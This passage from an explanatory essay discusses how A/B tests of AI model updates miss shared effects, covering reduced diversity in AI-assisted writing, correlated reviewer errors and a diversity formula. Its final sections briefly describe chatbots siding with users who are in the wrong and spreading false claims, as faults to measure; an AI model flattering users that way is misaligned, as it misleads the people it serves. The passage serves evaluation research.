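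*BAFF* (2026) describes a more direct check for systems that bid on advertising space. The company first gives a reference model all the traffic for two days, so that the model trains only on its own logs. It then mixes logs from two models, as an ordinary test would. Finally, it freezes five models and compares them on equal shares of live traffic to measure how much the shared data changed them.

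A language model whose weights stay fixed during a test can't learn from the other arm in this way. The risk returns if the company retrains the model on users' reactions, as Cursor does with Composer, and trains both versions on reactions from both arms. The risk is especially high in long comparisons, as when Twitter used its holdout to improve the ranked timeline.

### Better stories that resemble each other

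Some effects are visible only when people's outcomes are examined together. Suppose three people review a document and each misses a certain flaw 20% of the time. All three miss it 0.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if they all rely on one model and make the same mistakes. The average reviewer is equally accurate in both cases. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites evidence that widespread use of one system can produce such correlated errors.

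Creative work offers the clearest experimental evidence of a collective effect. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. They randomly assigned the writers to receive no help, the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by writers offered up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (suitability for the audience and for publication) than stories written without help, and the least creative writers gained most.

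The researchers then converted each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a 100-point scale, similarity was 0.87 points higher with one idea available and 0.72 points higher with five. These increases are modest, about a tenth of the range of scores among unaided writers, and no one could have noticed them by reading a single story.

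Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, found the same pattern with another model and extended the finding from stories to scientific hypotheses. One task asked why the stars might be disappearing one by one. Three sample answers from people blamed a cloud, energy-hungry aliens, and an artist erasing an illusion. The model's three sample answers all involved dark matter moving across the galaxy.

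They define diversity as the average dissimilarity between two randomly chosen answers. If a share x of people use the model, both answers come from users with probability x², both from non-users with probability (1 − x)², and one from each otherwise. Therefore

diversity = (1 − x)² D_H + x² D_A + 2x(1 − x) D_HA,

where D_H, D_A and D_HA are the average dissimilarities for two non-users, two users and one of each. Suppose these are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6. Diversity is 0.598 when a tenth of people use the model, 0.55 when half do, and 0.4 when everyone does. The first tenth of adoption causes only 1% of the eventual loss, whereas average quality changes in a straight line.

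A company can detect this before full adoption by comparing each answer only with others from the same arm. In the example, this gives 0.4 in one arm and 0.6 in the other, however small the test is. The standard error must be based on the number of people rather than the number of pairs, because 50 people's answers make 1,225 pairs.

How much diversity falls depends on how people use the model, so a single figure for the effect of "AI help" would be misleading. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, diversity fell most, compared with people working alone, when people copied the model's answer. It fell less when they edited the model's draft or had the model finish theirs. More detailed interaction and a mixture of models also reduced the loss. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that earlier studies rarely varied the stage at which people contribute, and *Designing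 human and generative AI collaboration* argues that organisations can limit the loss by designing that collaboration well.

### What both versions have in common

These experiments could detect the rise in similarity because one group worked without a model. Most tests of model updates have no such group. Suppose the average similarity between two people's texts is 0.40 without a model, 0.52 with the old version and 0.53 with the new one. An A/B test comparing the two versions would measure only the 0.01 difference between them. It would miss the rise of 0.12 that both versions share, along with any flattery or factual errors common to both.

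Successive versions of a model probably share many tendencies. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews research on narrowed output and reports that studies most consistently attribute it to post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. A company that changes this stage only slightly between versions is likely to reproduce its side effects.

Adding an arm without the model would reveal these effects, but people in it may use a competitor's model instead. Suppose chatbots raise the share of people who believe some false claim by 10 percentage points. If 60% of the no-model arm uses another chatbot with the same fault, the measured difference falls to 4 points, and detecting it takes about six times as many people. Those who use no chatbot may still read text that others wrote with one. Withholding the model from whole organisations would reduce this indirect exposure,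 but assigning people in clusters makes the estimate less precise.

It is easier to compare the models' output with an outside standard, such as human writing. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories from 10 language models with stories that people had written for a Reddit forum. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones, and changing the prompts or adding randomness did little to make them more varied. Because all ten models showed this tendency, using a rival's model as the control arm would probably not have exposed it.

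Other behaviours need other standards, such as verified facts for false statements, or the Reddit verdicts that Cheng and colleagues used for sycophancy. A company can score both versions against the same standard in a shadow replay. If the old version sides with 50% of users who are in the wrong and the new one with 51%, comparing them with the standard shows how serious the problem was before the change. To measure how those users would have handled their conflicts without a chatbot, the company would need an experimental arm without one.
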